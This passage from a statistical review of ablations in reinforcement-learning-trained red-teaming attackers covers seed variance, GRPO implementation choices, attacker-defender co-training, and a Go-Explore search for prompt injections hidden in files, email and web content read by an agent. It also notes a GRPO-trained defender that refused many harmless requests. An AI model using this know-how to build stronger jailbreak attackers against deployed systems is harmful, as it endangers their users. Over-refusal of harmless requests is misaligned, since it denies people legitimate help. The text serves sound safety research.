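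The seed also controlled different things across these studies. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a frozen model, and the seed set their starting values. Li Chen and colleagues started every run from one supervised checkpoint, as did Yu and colleagues, so all the runs in each study shared any effect of chance on that checkpoint. Their figures therefore describe variation in the reinforcement-learning stage only, as Yu and colleagues state. Many attackers also start with a supervised stage, and if a component affects that stage, an ablation of the component has to repeat both stages.

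Training may also collapse on occasional seeds, which three runs can easily miss. None of the fifteen reinforcement-learning runs in the table collapsed, but even fifteen clean runs from a single method would be consistent with a collapse rate of up to 18%. Authors also choose which checks to publish. The three studies with small spreads used their seed checks to support a new method or recipe, and a team whose results varied widely between seeds might have changed its method before publishing or left the check out.

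The Greek-language runs did agree on other measures. The models reasoned in Greek every time, and their median reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The seed standard deviation therefore depends on the measure as well as the training method. An attacker's success rate could vary widely between runs while the diversity of its prompts stays the same, or the reverse.

None of these four studies trained an attacker. Their models had correct answers to learn from and could already do a good part of the task before reinforcement learning began. An attacker facing a well-defended target may lack that initial ability. Few studies repeat attacker training, although one co-training study discussed later reports how attack diversity varied over three runs. A seed standard deviation below 1 point is therefore a poor default for planning an attacker ablation.

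### Spread that comes from the test

Some of the variation that people attribute to training comes from testing. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, showed that scores on small mathematics benchmarks depend strongly on the seed used to sample answers, even without retraining. The 2024 AIME competition, a common benchmark, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

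If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score has a standard deviation of 9.1 points when it answers each problem once. Averaging eight answers per problem reduces this to 3.2 points. Likewise, the success rate of an attacker tested once on each of 50 behaviours could have a standard deviation of up to 7.1 points, even if its weights don't change.

Scoring each finished attacker several times shows how much of the spread comes from training and how much from testing. Suppose five attackers have success rates with a standard deviation of 6 points, and repeated scoring of the same attacker has a standard deviation of 4. Variances add, so training accounts for a standard deviation of √(36 − 16), or about 4.5 points. If testing accounts for most of the spread, making more attempts per behaviour will reduce it and takes far less compute than adding training runs.

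The results of Yu and colleagues, by contrast, are puzzling because they vary less than one would expect from chance in testing alone. The main test had 250 attempts, ten on each of 25 tasks. If the attempts were independent and about half succeeded, the standard deviation would be about 3 percentage points. For the second test, which had only 100 attempts, it would be about 5. The measured standard deviations were between 0.6 and 1.0.

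This noise would be smaller if tasks nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, and the team's use of the same evaluation seeds for every checkpoint may also have reduced it. But for 100 attempts to vary by only 1 point, nearly all ten tasks in the second test would each have to give the same result on almost every attempt. The reported advantage of about 21 points on the main test would survive a spread several times greater, but the 5-point advantage on the second test may not.

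### An attack search with five seeds

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, repeated an attack on a language model and found far more variation. They targeted GPT-4o-mini, running as an agent that could use files, email, the web and a command line. The attacks were instructions hidden in material the agent read. To find action sequences that led the agent to obey them, the team used Go-Explore, an algorithm that archives the situations it reaches, returns to one of them and tries variations from there.

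The study uses Go-Explore, which comes from reinforcement learning research, as a search method. It doesn't train a policy or change any model's weights, so the study can't provide a seed standard deviation for a trained attacker. The study does show how results can vary when successes are rare and the search builds on its earlier finds.

The team compared two rules for deciding whether two situations are the same. One was based only on which tools the agent had used, and the other also included the user's messages. With five seeds each, the tools-only rule averaged 1.8 findings (standard deviation 1.3) and the more detailed rule averaged 4.6 (standard deviation 6.0). Individual runs produced between 0 and 16 findings. A finding is an alert from an automatic detector, and 70% to 90% of findings across the experiments were false alarms, so a difference in findings may not mean a difference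 in working attacks.

A single run produced the whole gap between the rules. The detailed rule gave 23 findings across five runs, 16 of them with seed 42, and the other four runs averaged 1.75. The reported standard deviation of 6.0 is also slightly low. Five values that include a 16 and have a mean of 4.6 must have a sample standard deviation above 6.0, so the team probably divided by five instead of four. Dividing by four gives about 6.7. With that correction, the 95% Welch interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +11 findings. By the power rule given earlier, confirming a difference of 2.8 findings would take about 47 runs per arm.

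Bhatt and colleagues nevertheless suggest that averages settle after three or four seeds. They base this on a running average over seeds added in one order, which starts at 16 with seed 42 and falls towards 4.6. If seed 42 had come last, the average would have been 1.75 after four seeds and looked settled, then jumped to 4.6.

In two-fifths of possible orders, the first three seeds don't include seed 42, and the running average after them is at most 2.3. A running average also becomes smoother because each new run has less weight, even if the average is far from the true mean. After all five seeds, the 95% interval for the mean is still about ±8 findings. The team acknowledges that it tried only one order and calculated no intervals, and it settles for the weaker claim that a single seed is unreliable, which its data support well.

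The same problem affects the study's ablations, most of which used only seed 42. Adding reward bonuses to the detailed rule reduced the count from 16 findings to 1, which the team describes as a 94% collapse. But 16 was the highest count from five seeds, and the other four averaged 1.75 without any bonuses, so changing only the seed would have produced about the same drop. The number of tool calls also fell from 84 to 7, which may point to a real effect, but this comparison relies on the same two runs.

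A second set of results suggests that outcomes can vary even when the seed is fixed. In one experiment with seed 42, the baseline search produced 2 findings, targeted prompts produced 13 and reward bonuses produced 18. In another experiment with seed 42, the tools-only search produced 14, targeted prompts 0 and reward bonuses 2. The time limits or other settings may have differed. Another likely reason is that the target sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, which the attacker's seed may not have controlled. Differences between the arms of an ablation may therefore still be due to chance, even if every arm uses the same seed.

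### When a component changes the spread

The two rules in the Go-Explore study seem to differ more in their spread than in their typical result. If findings occurred independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation would equal the square root of the mean, or about 1.3 for the tools-only rule and 2.1 for the detailed one. The tools-only rule fits this well, but the detailed rule varied about three times as much as predicted, as it might if an early success sometimes leads the search to many more. A single run of 16 is weak evidence for this, but comparing only the means would give no reason to consider it.

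A more direct example comes from *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter attacker to pursue goals described in ordinary language. The best version succeeded on 85% of attacks for the kinds of goals it had trained on, up from 34% before training. Training did not make the attacks more diverse, so the team added a diversity reward for prompts that differed from a fixed set written by the same model before training.

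In one configuration, the diversity reward slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on new goals, and it made the successful attacks more varied. When Padmakumar and colleagues added the same reward to their best configuration, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded, even on the training goals. They call the collapse inexplicable and suggest that more tuning might fix it, but they did not have the computing power to investigate.

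The two configurations used different targets and judges, and one trained for one epoch (a pass through the training data) while the other trained for three. The collapse may therefore come from an interaction between the diversity reward and these settings, in which case it would probably happen again with a new seed. It could also be chance. If the reward made one run in three collapse regardless of the other settings, exactly one of two runs would collapse 44% of the time. Training both configurations several times, with and without the reward, would distinguish between these explanations.

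The size of the rewards may also have contributed. The appendix on diversity gives a reward of 0.2 for a successful attack in both configurations, although the paper elsewhere gives 1.0 for the best one. The diversity reward had equal weight in the total. With a reward of only 0.2 for success, an attacker might have earned more by writing unusual prompts that failed. That can't be the full explanation, because the configuration that worked had the same 0.2, but an ablation of the diversity reward would also need to vary the reward for success.

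Detecting a change in spread takes more runs than ablations usually include. With five runs per arm and normally distributed results, one arm's standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With ten runs per arm, it has to be about twice as large, and with 20 about 1.6 times. Detecting a change in how often runs collapse is also hard. If none of the five runs in one arm collapses, four of the five in the other have to collapse for the difference to be significant. Most ablations therefore have too few runs to measure how often collapse happens, though they can show that it does.

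### The average run or the best run

A component that sometimes makes training collapse can lower the average success rate and still be worth using. Suppose an attacker succeeds on about 40% of behaviours without a diversity reward. With the reward, seven runs in ten reach about 50% and the other three collapse to about 5%. Apart from the collapses, the success rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, with or without the reward.

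| | Without diversity reward | With diversity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many runs | 40% | 36.5% |
| Expected best of five runs | 43.5% | 52.6% |
| Chance of at least one collapse in five runs | 0% | 83% |
| Chance that a single run beats one from the other arm | 31% | 69% |

The reward lowers the average by 3.5 points but raises the expected best of five by about 9. In an ablation with three runs per arm, there would be no collapse 34% of the time, and the reward would then appear to add about 10 points. If one of the three runs collapsed, the reward would appear to cause a loss of about 5.

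A tester who trains five attackers to look for faults in a model should care about the best of the five. The collapsed runs waste computing time, though the tester might stop them early, and they don't make the successful attackers any worse. The average of 36.5% doesn't describe a typical run, because runs come out near either 50% or 5%.

The choice is harder for a tester who can train only once, because the diversity reward gives the better attacker 69% of the time but a nearly useless one 30% of the time. If a weak attacker might lead the tester to declare the target safe, training without the reward is better. A researcher who wants to explain what the reward does to training needs both the average and the collapse rate.

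Henderson and colleagues criticised papers for selecting their top runs, because readers took those results as typical. Reporting the best of five runs is legitimate if the paper says so and gives both arms five runs. The tester should also choose the best attacker on one set of behaviours and measure it on another. In the arm without the reward, using the same 400 behaviours for both steps would overstate the winner's success rate by nearly 2 percentage points, because the winner is selected partly for its luck on those behaviours.

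Estimating the best of five also takes more than five runs, since five runs provide only one example of a best result. With ten runs, a researcher can average the best results from all 252 possible sets of five. These sets overlap heavily, so the estimate is still rough, but it uses all the runs.

Even the best single attacker may be the wrong choice for a tester who wants to find as many different faults as possible. Two attackers with success rates of 40% may together expose more faults than one with 50%, if they find different weaknesses. Bhatt and colleagues pooled searches run with different seeds and found four types of attack with about 20 searches. Running 100 searches raised the number of verified attacks to 54 but added no new types. For this kind of testing, an ablation should compare how many distinct faults each arm finds with the same number of runs.

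## The same method in different code

Repeating a run with new seeds leaves the code unchanged, so the standard deviation across seeds doesn't cover differences between implementations. Besides the scale of the rewards, the code determines where to clip gradients, how to set the starting weights and how to average the loss. Researchers rarely ablate these choices because they rarely list them as components. But an ablation measures a component's effect under one particular set of these choices.

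### Three versions of TRPO

Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO in three public codebases, with five seeds per configuration and two million steps of experience per run. The table shows final scores with standard errors. Tanh and ReLU are two functions that a network can apply between its layers.

| Codebase | Hopping robot, tanh | Running robot, tanh | Running robot, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 | 3,041 ± 161 |
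| rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 | 784 ± 352 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 | 1,045 ± 114 |

The original code and Baselines score about the same on the hopping robot. On the running robot with tanh, their scores differ by 1,734 points, or nearly six standard errors, which is far too much to be explained by random seeds.

The last two columns are in effect the same small ablation run in three codebases. Switching from tanh to ReLU gains 1,102 points in the original code and 840 in Baselines, but loses 50 in rllab. The rllab runs vary so much that the true effect there could be a gain of about 1,000 points, so some of this disagreement may be chance. Still, a researcher who used only rllab would have had no reason to think the choice of activation function mattered.

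The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the code. The rllab version estimated expected rewards with a linear function, while the others used a neural network. In the comparison at default settings, rllab and the original code also used batches of 20,000 steps, while Baselines used 5,000. Results were inconsistent even within a single codebase. The published average for TRPO in rllab on the running robot was 1,914, but Henderson and colleagues got 3,576 from rllab with the same number of iterations.

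Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested such choices in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. PPO's clipped objective was supposed to explain why it beat TRPO, but the standard PPO code also contained nine smaller changes, including reward scaling, a different way of setting the starting weights and a learning rate that falls during training. The researchers trained both algorithms with and without these changes and found that the changes accounted for most of PPO's advantage. With the changes in place, PPO did about as well without clipping as with it. In Schulman and colleagues' ablation, removing clipping had ruined the average score, but the two studies used different code and tasks, so each result may well be right for its own set-up.

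### Choices inside GRPO

GRPO leaves many such choices to the programmer, including how to average the loss. The original version averages over the tokens in each output and then over outputs. If one attack has 50 tokens and another has 200, each token of the longer attack counts a quarter as much as each token of the shorter one. The loss that Bullwinkel and colleagues give for their method, AdvGRPO, instead divides by the total number of tokens, so every token counts equally and the longer attack has four times the total weight of the shorter one.

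*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a study of language models trained on mathematics, argues that the original averaging makes wrong answers grow longer because the penalty on each token shrinks as the answer gets longer. An attacker's prompts could grow longer for the same reason while most of its attacks fail, and a researcher might mistakenly attribute the longer prompts to a reward term.

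The same study also recommends not dividing by the group's standard deviation. This division has a large effect when a judge gives graded scores. In AdvGRPO, the judge's attack score is a product of whole-number ratings divided by 200, so the smallest score above zero is 0.005. If four attacks score 0.005, 0, 0 and 0, the plain GRPO formula gives the first an advantage of +1.73, the same as it would give a complete success among three failures. An arbitrary difference in the judge's ratings can therefore affect training as much as a real success.

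Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Few people would consider this constant part of the method, but raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowers the advantage in this example from 1.66 to 0.31.

With several rewards, the order of operations matters too. The code can add the rewards and then normalise the total, or normalise each reward within the group and then add them. AdvGRPO does the latter, using a technique called GDPO. Take four invented attacks, scored for the reply they drew and for the quality of the prompt, with the prompt score at half weight as in AdvGRPO:

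| Attack | Reply score | Prompt score | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.35 | −1.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.96 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.96 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.58 | +1.23 |

Only the fourth attack had any success. The attacker becomes less likely to repeat it if the code adds the rewards before normalising them, and more likely to if the code normalises them first. The rewards and weights are the same in both cases, so two teams could ablate the prompt reward, describe the ablation in the same words and reach opposite conclusions about whether the reward helps.

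Normalisation also changes the strength of the KL penalty. GRPO rescales the rewards but not the penalty, so a weight of 0.1 is a stronger constraint, in units of the original reward, when rewards are more spread out. A weight copied from another paper may therefore constrain the attacker more or less than it did there.

### Whether GRPO can train attacker and defender together

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdvGame, which trains an attacker and a defender as separate models. One of the paper's preferred versions uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a judge picks the better of two outputs and training makes that one more likely relative to the other. Another version uses GRPO, with the judge giving each output a numerical score. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO's rewards fluctuated widely and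 the defender was weaker. Ready-made attacks from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, succeeded against the GRPO defender 14.9% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the DPO version.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same Qwen model as a defender with GRPO and describe their runs as stable. The two papers seem to contradict each other, but GRPO was not the only thing that differed between the AdvGame versions. Paulus and colleagues' ablations of the DPO version show how much the other differences matter:

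| AdvGame version | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| DPO, judge scores outputs one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| DPO, outputs sampled from the current weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% |

The standard DPO version samples from a moving average of recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Dropping that average, or scoring outputs one at a time, made the DPO defender about as weak as the GRPO defender or weaker. GRPO in its usual form also lacks the average and scores outputs one at a time, so the gap between 4.7% and 14.9% may have little to do with its update rule. Paulus and colleagues ran further GRPO versions with both kinds of judging and sampling. They don't claim that the problem is general, and they suggest that better tuning and rewards might fix it.

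The result also depends on the model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO produced the defender that was hardest to attack, at 1.7% on HarmBench against 7.4% for DPO. This was partly because the GRPO defender refused too much. It complied with 46% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, compared with 70% for the DPO defender and 99% for the original model.

The two teams also mean different things by stability, so the same run could be unstable by one team's measure and stable by the other's. Paulus and colleagues looked at the attacker's and defender's rewards. Under GRPO both swung widely, and the defender's declined on validation prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues point mainly to the defender's helpfulness on harmless requests, which stayed high. Their attacker and defender rewards also fluctuated, settling after around 500 steps. They chose the checkpoint at which the attack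 reward levelled off, so any later decline would not affect their results.

The finished defenders are not very different either. Both teams started from the same Qwen model and used a 7-billion-parameter attacker:

| Benchmark | ASR before and after, AdvGame with GRPO | ASR before and after, AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% to 14.9% (down 53%) | 18.8% to 8.1% (down 57%) |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% to 22.3% (down 68%) | 85.9% to 31.7% (down 63%) |
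| DAN | 36.3% to 31.7% (down 13%) | 39.3% to 25.7% (down 35%) |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% to 8.0% (down 79%) | 23.7% to 2.0% (down 92%) |

AdvGRPO did clearly better on DAN and WildGuardTest, but the supposedly failed method and the successful one produced about the same relative improvement on the first two benchmarks. The "before" figures describe the same unmodified model but differ by up to 16 points, probably because the teams used different judges and perhaps different subsets of the prompts.

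Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their own measurements with scores copied from the AdvGame paper. They report that their defender complies with 95.6% of harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark, against 81.2% for AdvGame's DPO version. But the untrained model scored 95.6% in their evaluation and 82.4% in AdvGame's, so neither method changed compliance much, and nearly the whole gap comes from differences between the evaluations.

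### What differs between the set-ups

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a third method, Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The model is trained with REINFORCE++. Like GRPO, REINFORCE++ needs no value function, but it normalises over a whole batch instead of a group of answers to one prompt. Liu and colleagues normalised the two roles separately and found this critical, because the roles have opposing rewards.

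| | AdvGame with GRPO | AdvGRPO | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Separate | Separate | One model, two roles |
| Attacker at the start | Ordinary chat model | Already trained to attack | Ordinary chat model |
| Harmful requests | WildJailbreak | AdvBench | WildJailbreak |
| Updates | Both models together | Ten steps each in turn | Both roles together |
| Reward | Numerical scores | Graded scores for replies and prompts | Yes-or-no labels |
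| Normalisation | Within each group | Each reward separately, then over the batch | Over the batch, by role |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 | WildGuard-7B |
| KL weight | 0.1 | 0.1 for attacker, 0.05 for defender | 0.01 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.0000005 |
| Longest training | 1,000 steps | 500 steps | 200 steps |

The AdvGame column covers the Qwen experiments. The table leaves out many smaller differences, such as which library was used and whether training changed all the weights. AdvGRPO trained only small adapters, which may limit how far a bad update can move the model.

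Three explanations for AdvGRPO's stability look weaker than the others. In their own ablation, Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the GDPO normalisation, the ten-step alternation and the attacker's head start one at a time, and every version stayed stable by their measure. So none of the three is necessary on its own, though any one of them might make up for the loss of another. The graded rewards, the stronger judge, the adapters and the shorter training remain possible explanations. Chance does too, because the AdvGame tables give one score per version with no spread across seeds.

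### Whether co-training keeps attacks varied

Liu and colleagues report that attacks from self-play were 17.8% more diverse than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender, by a measure based on sentence embeddings. They also had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86% of the time, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks. Their curves of diversity during training are averages over three runs.

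Bullwinkel and colleagues write that GRPO tends to collapse attack diversity, and suggest this may be why their co-trained defender did poorly on unfamiliar attacks. But they measured diversity in attackers trained against a frozen GPT-4.1, not in co-trained ones. The frozen-target setup corresponds to the attacker-only arm of Liu and colleagues' study, where diversity also collapsed.

Self-RedTeam's result on whether attacks stay varied during co-training may not hold for AdvGRPO. A changing defender may force the attacker to keep finding new approaches, which would help AdvGRPO too. But AdvGRPO starts co-training with an attacker already trained against a fixed target. If that attacker has narrowed to a few approaches, it will rarely try others, and training can only reward attacks that the attacker writes.

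A changing opponent is also not enough by itself to keep attacks varied. Self-RedTeam lets the model reason privately before each move. When Liu and colleagues removed this reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all, less varied even than those of the attacker trained alone. The AdvGRPO attackers in the diversity study had no reasoning step. Reasoning may therefore matter as much as co-training, or the two may only work together.

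The KL penalty is a less likely explanation. Self-RedTeam's weight of 0.01 is a tenth of AdvGRPO's, and a weaker penalty should make collapse more likely, although the weights aren't strictly comparable. Loss of randomness in word choice doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of preserving randomness, with one attacker each. The first raised the embedding measure from 0.30 to 0.34 but cut the success rate from 84% to 73%, and the second changed neither. In all cases the attackers used a narrow set of approaches.

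The papers also measure different kinds of variety. Liu and colleagues compared attacks written for many different requests, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues compared eight attacks on the same request. An attacker that used a different approach for each request, but repeated it in every attack on that request, would look varied by the first measure and repetitive by the second. The attackers may also have collapsed in different ways. Liu and colleagues' attacker-only model drifted away from the requests it was given, towards a few topics. AdvGRPO rewards attackers for staying on the request, and its attackers stayed on it but reused the same framing.

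Self-RedTeam's attacker succeeded less often as its defender improved, and training is less likely to narrow an attacker to one approach when few of its attacks succeed. A tester has little use for diversity among failed attacks. Comparing only the successful attacks in each arm would show whether self-play finds more weaknesses or only produces a wider variety of failed attacks.

### What new code can show

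One working implementation is enough to show that GRPO can train an attacker and defender together and produce a much safer defender, and AdvGRPO provides one. It can't show why the AdvGame version did worse, because too much changed at once. The table lists nine differences between the two, which would allow 512 combinations even if each had only two options.

To find the cause, a team would have to start with one codebase and bring in parts of the other. Testing half of the remaining differences at a time would narrow nine candidates to one in about four rounds. This only works if a single difference is responsible, and each round needs several seeds. If the failure requires two differences together, the team would need a factorial design like the one Engstrom and colleagues used.

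Re-implementation is much better at showing which findings hold when the code changes. Perez and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Bullwinkel and colleagues all found that an attacker trained alone against a fixed target becomes repetitive. They used different algorithms, models and code, so a quirk of one program can't explain all three results.

The claim that a learning attacker produces a better defender has also held up, though less firmly. On WildJailbreak, AdvGame's DPO defender had an ASR of 8.5% when the attacker trained with it and 16.6% when the attacker learned only the required format. In Self-RedTeam's final recipe, with a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.2% with self-play and 50.5% with a fixed set of attacks. On DAN, the learning attacker lowered AdvGame's ASR by nearly 5 points but made no difference to Self-RedTeam's final recipe. Both teams took their training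 requests from WildJailbreak, so their agreement on that benchmark could depend on shared data.

### One codebase for every method

Running all the methods in one codebase, as RedRFT does for trained attackers, gives them the same library, judge and data. This removes the kind of mismatch that spoiled the XSTest comparison and makes differences between arms much easier to interpret.

However, sharing code doesn't make a comparison fair to every method. AdvGame compared DPO and GRPO in one codebase with the same KL weight throughout, but a setting that suits one algorithm may handicap the other. A bug or an odd default can also interact with the component being removed. For instance, removing a reward term changes the overall scale of the rewards unless the code normalises them, so without normalisation the ablation measures the effect of the new scale as well as that of the missing term.

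Every result from a shared codebase therefore depends on that codebase, and running more seeds doesn't remove the dependence. If ten teams use it and agree, the reason may be a quirk in the code. Repeating the whole ablation in a second, independently written codebase would take a lot of compute, but a team could train just the full method and its most important ablated version there. With five seeds each, that would take ten runs.

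## How published ablations of trained attackers are done

Published ablations usually stay within one codebase and use few runs. Practice varies among the six papers compared here, which all train an attacker by reinforcement learning and report an ablation. They are a convenience sample of well-known and recent methods, so the counts below describe only these six papers.

The sample includes the curiosity method of Hong and colleagues, the multi-step attacker of Beutel and colleagues, the co-training method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, and three other papers. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, so that each adapts to the others. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) rewarded an attacker for covering many harmful topics. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten small attackers in different styles and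 used a selection rule that learns which style works best on a given target.

| Study | Components ablated | Training runs per arm | What the interval covers | Design | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Entropy bonus, two novelty rewards | 3 in the main experiments, whose setting the ablation reuses | 95% bootstrap interval in the main experiments | Combinations of the three terms | 1 |
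| Beutel and colleagues | Goal-specific and similarity rewards, multi-step training, style-based diversity reward | 3 | Spread across runs | Components added in steps | 1 |
| Ding and colleagues | Realistic context, consistency reward, training algorithm, topic-diversity term | Not stated | Spread across runs, for two arms only | One at a time, plus additions to two rival methods | 1 |
| Ziakas and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, style selection; separately, the type of reward | Not stated | No interval | Full factorial with four arms; reward types compared separately | 1, or 2 for reward types |
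| Tan and colleagues | Co-training loop, diversity penalty; separately, extra training targets | Not stated | No interval | Full factorial with four arms; extra targets removed separately | 2, or 3 for extra targets |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Reward normalisation, ten-step alternation, attacker's head start | 3 | Standard deviation across runs | One at a time | 1 defender |

Three of the six papers report the number of runs, which is three in each case. A fourth reports a spread across runs but not the number of runs, and the other two report neither. The only two complete factorial designs are in those last two papers. Four of the six papers used a single target or defender throughout, and none used more than three.

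### How much trained attackers vary

Beutel and colleagues trained three versions of each method, so their results roughly indicate the standard deviation across seeds for real attackers. They warn of "significant variance across runs", and their jailbreaking results show it. Style diversity in the table measures how much attacks differ after removing the part of each embedding that reflects the attack's goal.

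| Method | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from a moderation model only | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 96% ± 5 |
| Curiosity method | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 69% ± 42 |
| Goal-specific and similarity rewards | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 89% ± 5 |
| The same, with multi-step training | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 86% ± 9 |
| The same, with the style-based diversity reward | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 79% ± 13 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations, the curiosity result could have come from two runs that succeeded about 93% of the time and one that succeeded about 20% of the time. In that case, no run had a success rate close to the 69% average.

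With the paper's three prompt-injection attackers and two arms from Ding and colleagues, there are ten trained attackers with a reported spread in success rate across runs. If these spreads are standard deviations, they range from 3 to 42 percentage points, with a median of about 8. Most are calculated from only three runs, so they are imprecise. The spreads are still far larger than the 1 point or less found in language models trained on tasks with correct answers. With a standard deviation of 8 points, detecting a 5-point effect would take about 40 runs per arm.

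The table also shows why an ablation is harder to confirm than a whole method. Style diversity rises by 0.43, or about nine standard errors, from the moderation reward alone to the final method. The last two steps together raise it by 0.17, which is also significant under a Welch test. Neither step is significant on its own, because both comparisons involve the multi-step version, which varied so much between runs.

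Another drawback of adding components in steps is that the credit each one gets depends on the order. If two rewards both prevent repetition, the one added first gets credit for the benefit they share, and the one added second looks weak. Removing them one at a time from the full method would make both look weak.

### Three removals from AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 12 defenders for 300 steps each in their ablation, with three seeds for the full recipe and three for each of three reduced versions. The first reduced version adds up the rewards instead of normalising each separately. The second switches between training the attacker and the defender after every step instead of every ten. The third starts with an ordinary model as the attacker instead of one already trained to attack.

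| Version | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | WildGuardTest ASR | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 95.6 ± 1.8 | 73.3 ± 0.2 |
| No separate normalisation | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 | 96.8 ± 2.1 | 73.3 ± 0.1 |
| Switching every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 96.3 ± 1.0 | 73.5 ± 0.1 |
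| No head start | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 | 96.9 ± 1.0 | 73.3 ± 0.1 |

All figures are percentages, with standard deviations across seeds. XSTest compliance is the share of harmless requests that the defender answers, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

The paper concludes that the full recipe is the safest on average, and that separate normalisation and the head start appear especially important. Removing them raised the WildJailbreak ASR by 8.6 and 10.3 points respectively. But the reduced versions varied so much between seeds that the 95% Welch intervals around these differences are about ±33 and ±38 points. If the standard deviations are right, confirming effects of this size would take about 25 runs per arm.

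None of the twelve safety comparisons is significant at the 5% level. The closest to significance was removing the head start, which raised the ASR on HarmBench by 2.2 points (p ≈ 0.12).

Eleven of the twelve comparisons favour the full recipe and the other is a tie, but the comparisons are not independent. They all use the same three full runs, and the same 12 defenders produced the results on all four benchmarks. If no component made any difference, the full recipe would have the lowest average on a given benchmark one time in four. A defender that resists one set of attacks probably resists others too, so the full recipe could easily come out lowest on several benchmarks at once by chance.

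A single bad run in each case may explain the large WildJailbreak averages. Two runs at 21.8%, the full recipe's average, and one at 47.6% would give exactly the mean and standard deviation reported for the version without separate normalisation. Two runs at about 22% and one at about 52% would match the version without a head start. Other sets of three scores would also fit, so checking this would require the individual scores.

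If this is what happened, the two components might prevent occasional failures, which would make them worth having. But the result could also be luck. If two of the 12 runs failed for reasons unrelated to the components, there would be a 55% chance that neither was one of the three full runs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that removing components tends to make safety less consistent across seeds. With three runs per arm, one standard deviation has to be about 6.2 times the other for the difference to be significant. The largest ratio in their results is 4.2, for the version without separate normalisation on HarmBench, and that version varied less than the full recipe on DAN.

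The evidence that the components don't affect usefulness is better. The 90% intervals for the differences in XSTest compliance all lie within 5 points of zero, and those for MMLU lie within about half a point. Three runs are enough here because these scores vary little between seeds. Checking the intervals this way isn't a formal equivalence test, but few people would consider a half-point difference on MMLU important.

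Two of the removals also need careful interpretation. The attacker's head start is a separate training stage of 200 steps in the paper's standard settings, so removing it also reduces the attacker's total training. The effect might come from the extra steps rather than their order. One could test this by giving an attacker without the head start the same number of additional steps during co-training. The version that switches every step still alternates between the two models, so it tests the length of the turns rather than alternation itself.

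The ablation is better replicated than the paper's main results, which come from one co-training run per setting. The full recipe's averages in the ablation nearly match the results of the main run with a 14-billion-parameter attacker, so those results don't look unusually lucky. That run had an attack success rate of 4.7% on HarmBench and 21.2% on WildJailbreak.

But the paper also cites the weaker defender produced by a 7-billion-parameter attacker as evidence that strong attackers matter. On WildJailbreak, that defender's ASR was 31.7%, a gap of 10.5 points. With a seed standard deviation of 5.4, two single runs have to differ by about 15 points for the difference to be significant.

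### The loop and the penalty in TriPlay-RL

Tan and colleagues tested what keeps an attacker's prompts varied by training attackers with and without the co-training loop, and with and without a penalty for prompts that resemble earlier successful ones. Their diversity score is 1 minus the average of two similarity measures, one based on shared word sequences and the other on sentence embeddings.

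| Version | Diversity | ASR, Nemotron Nano 8B | ASR, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Loop only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The paper's text gives the attacker with neither part a 2.8% success rate against Llama, but its table gives 0.2%. The text probably repeats the penalty-only attacker's figure by mistake.

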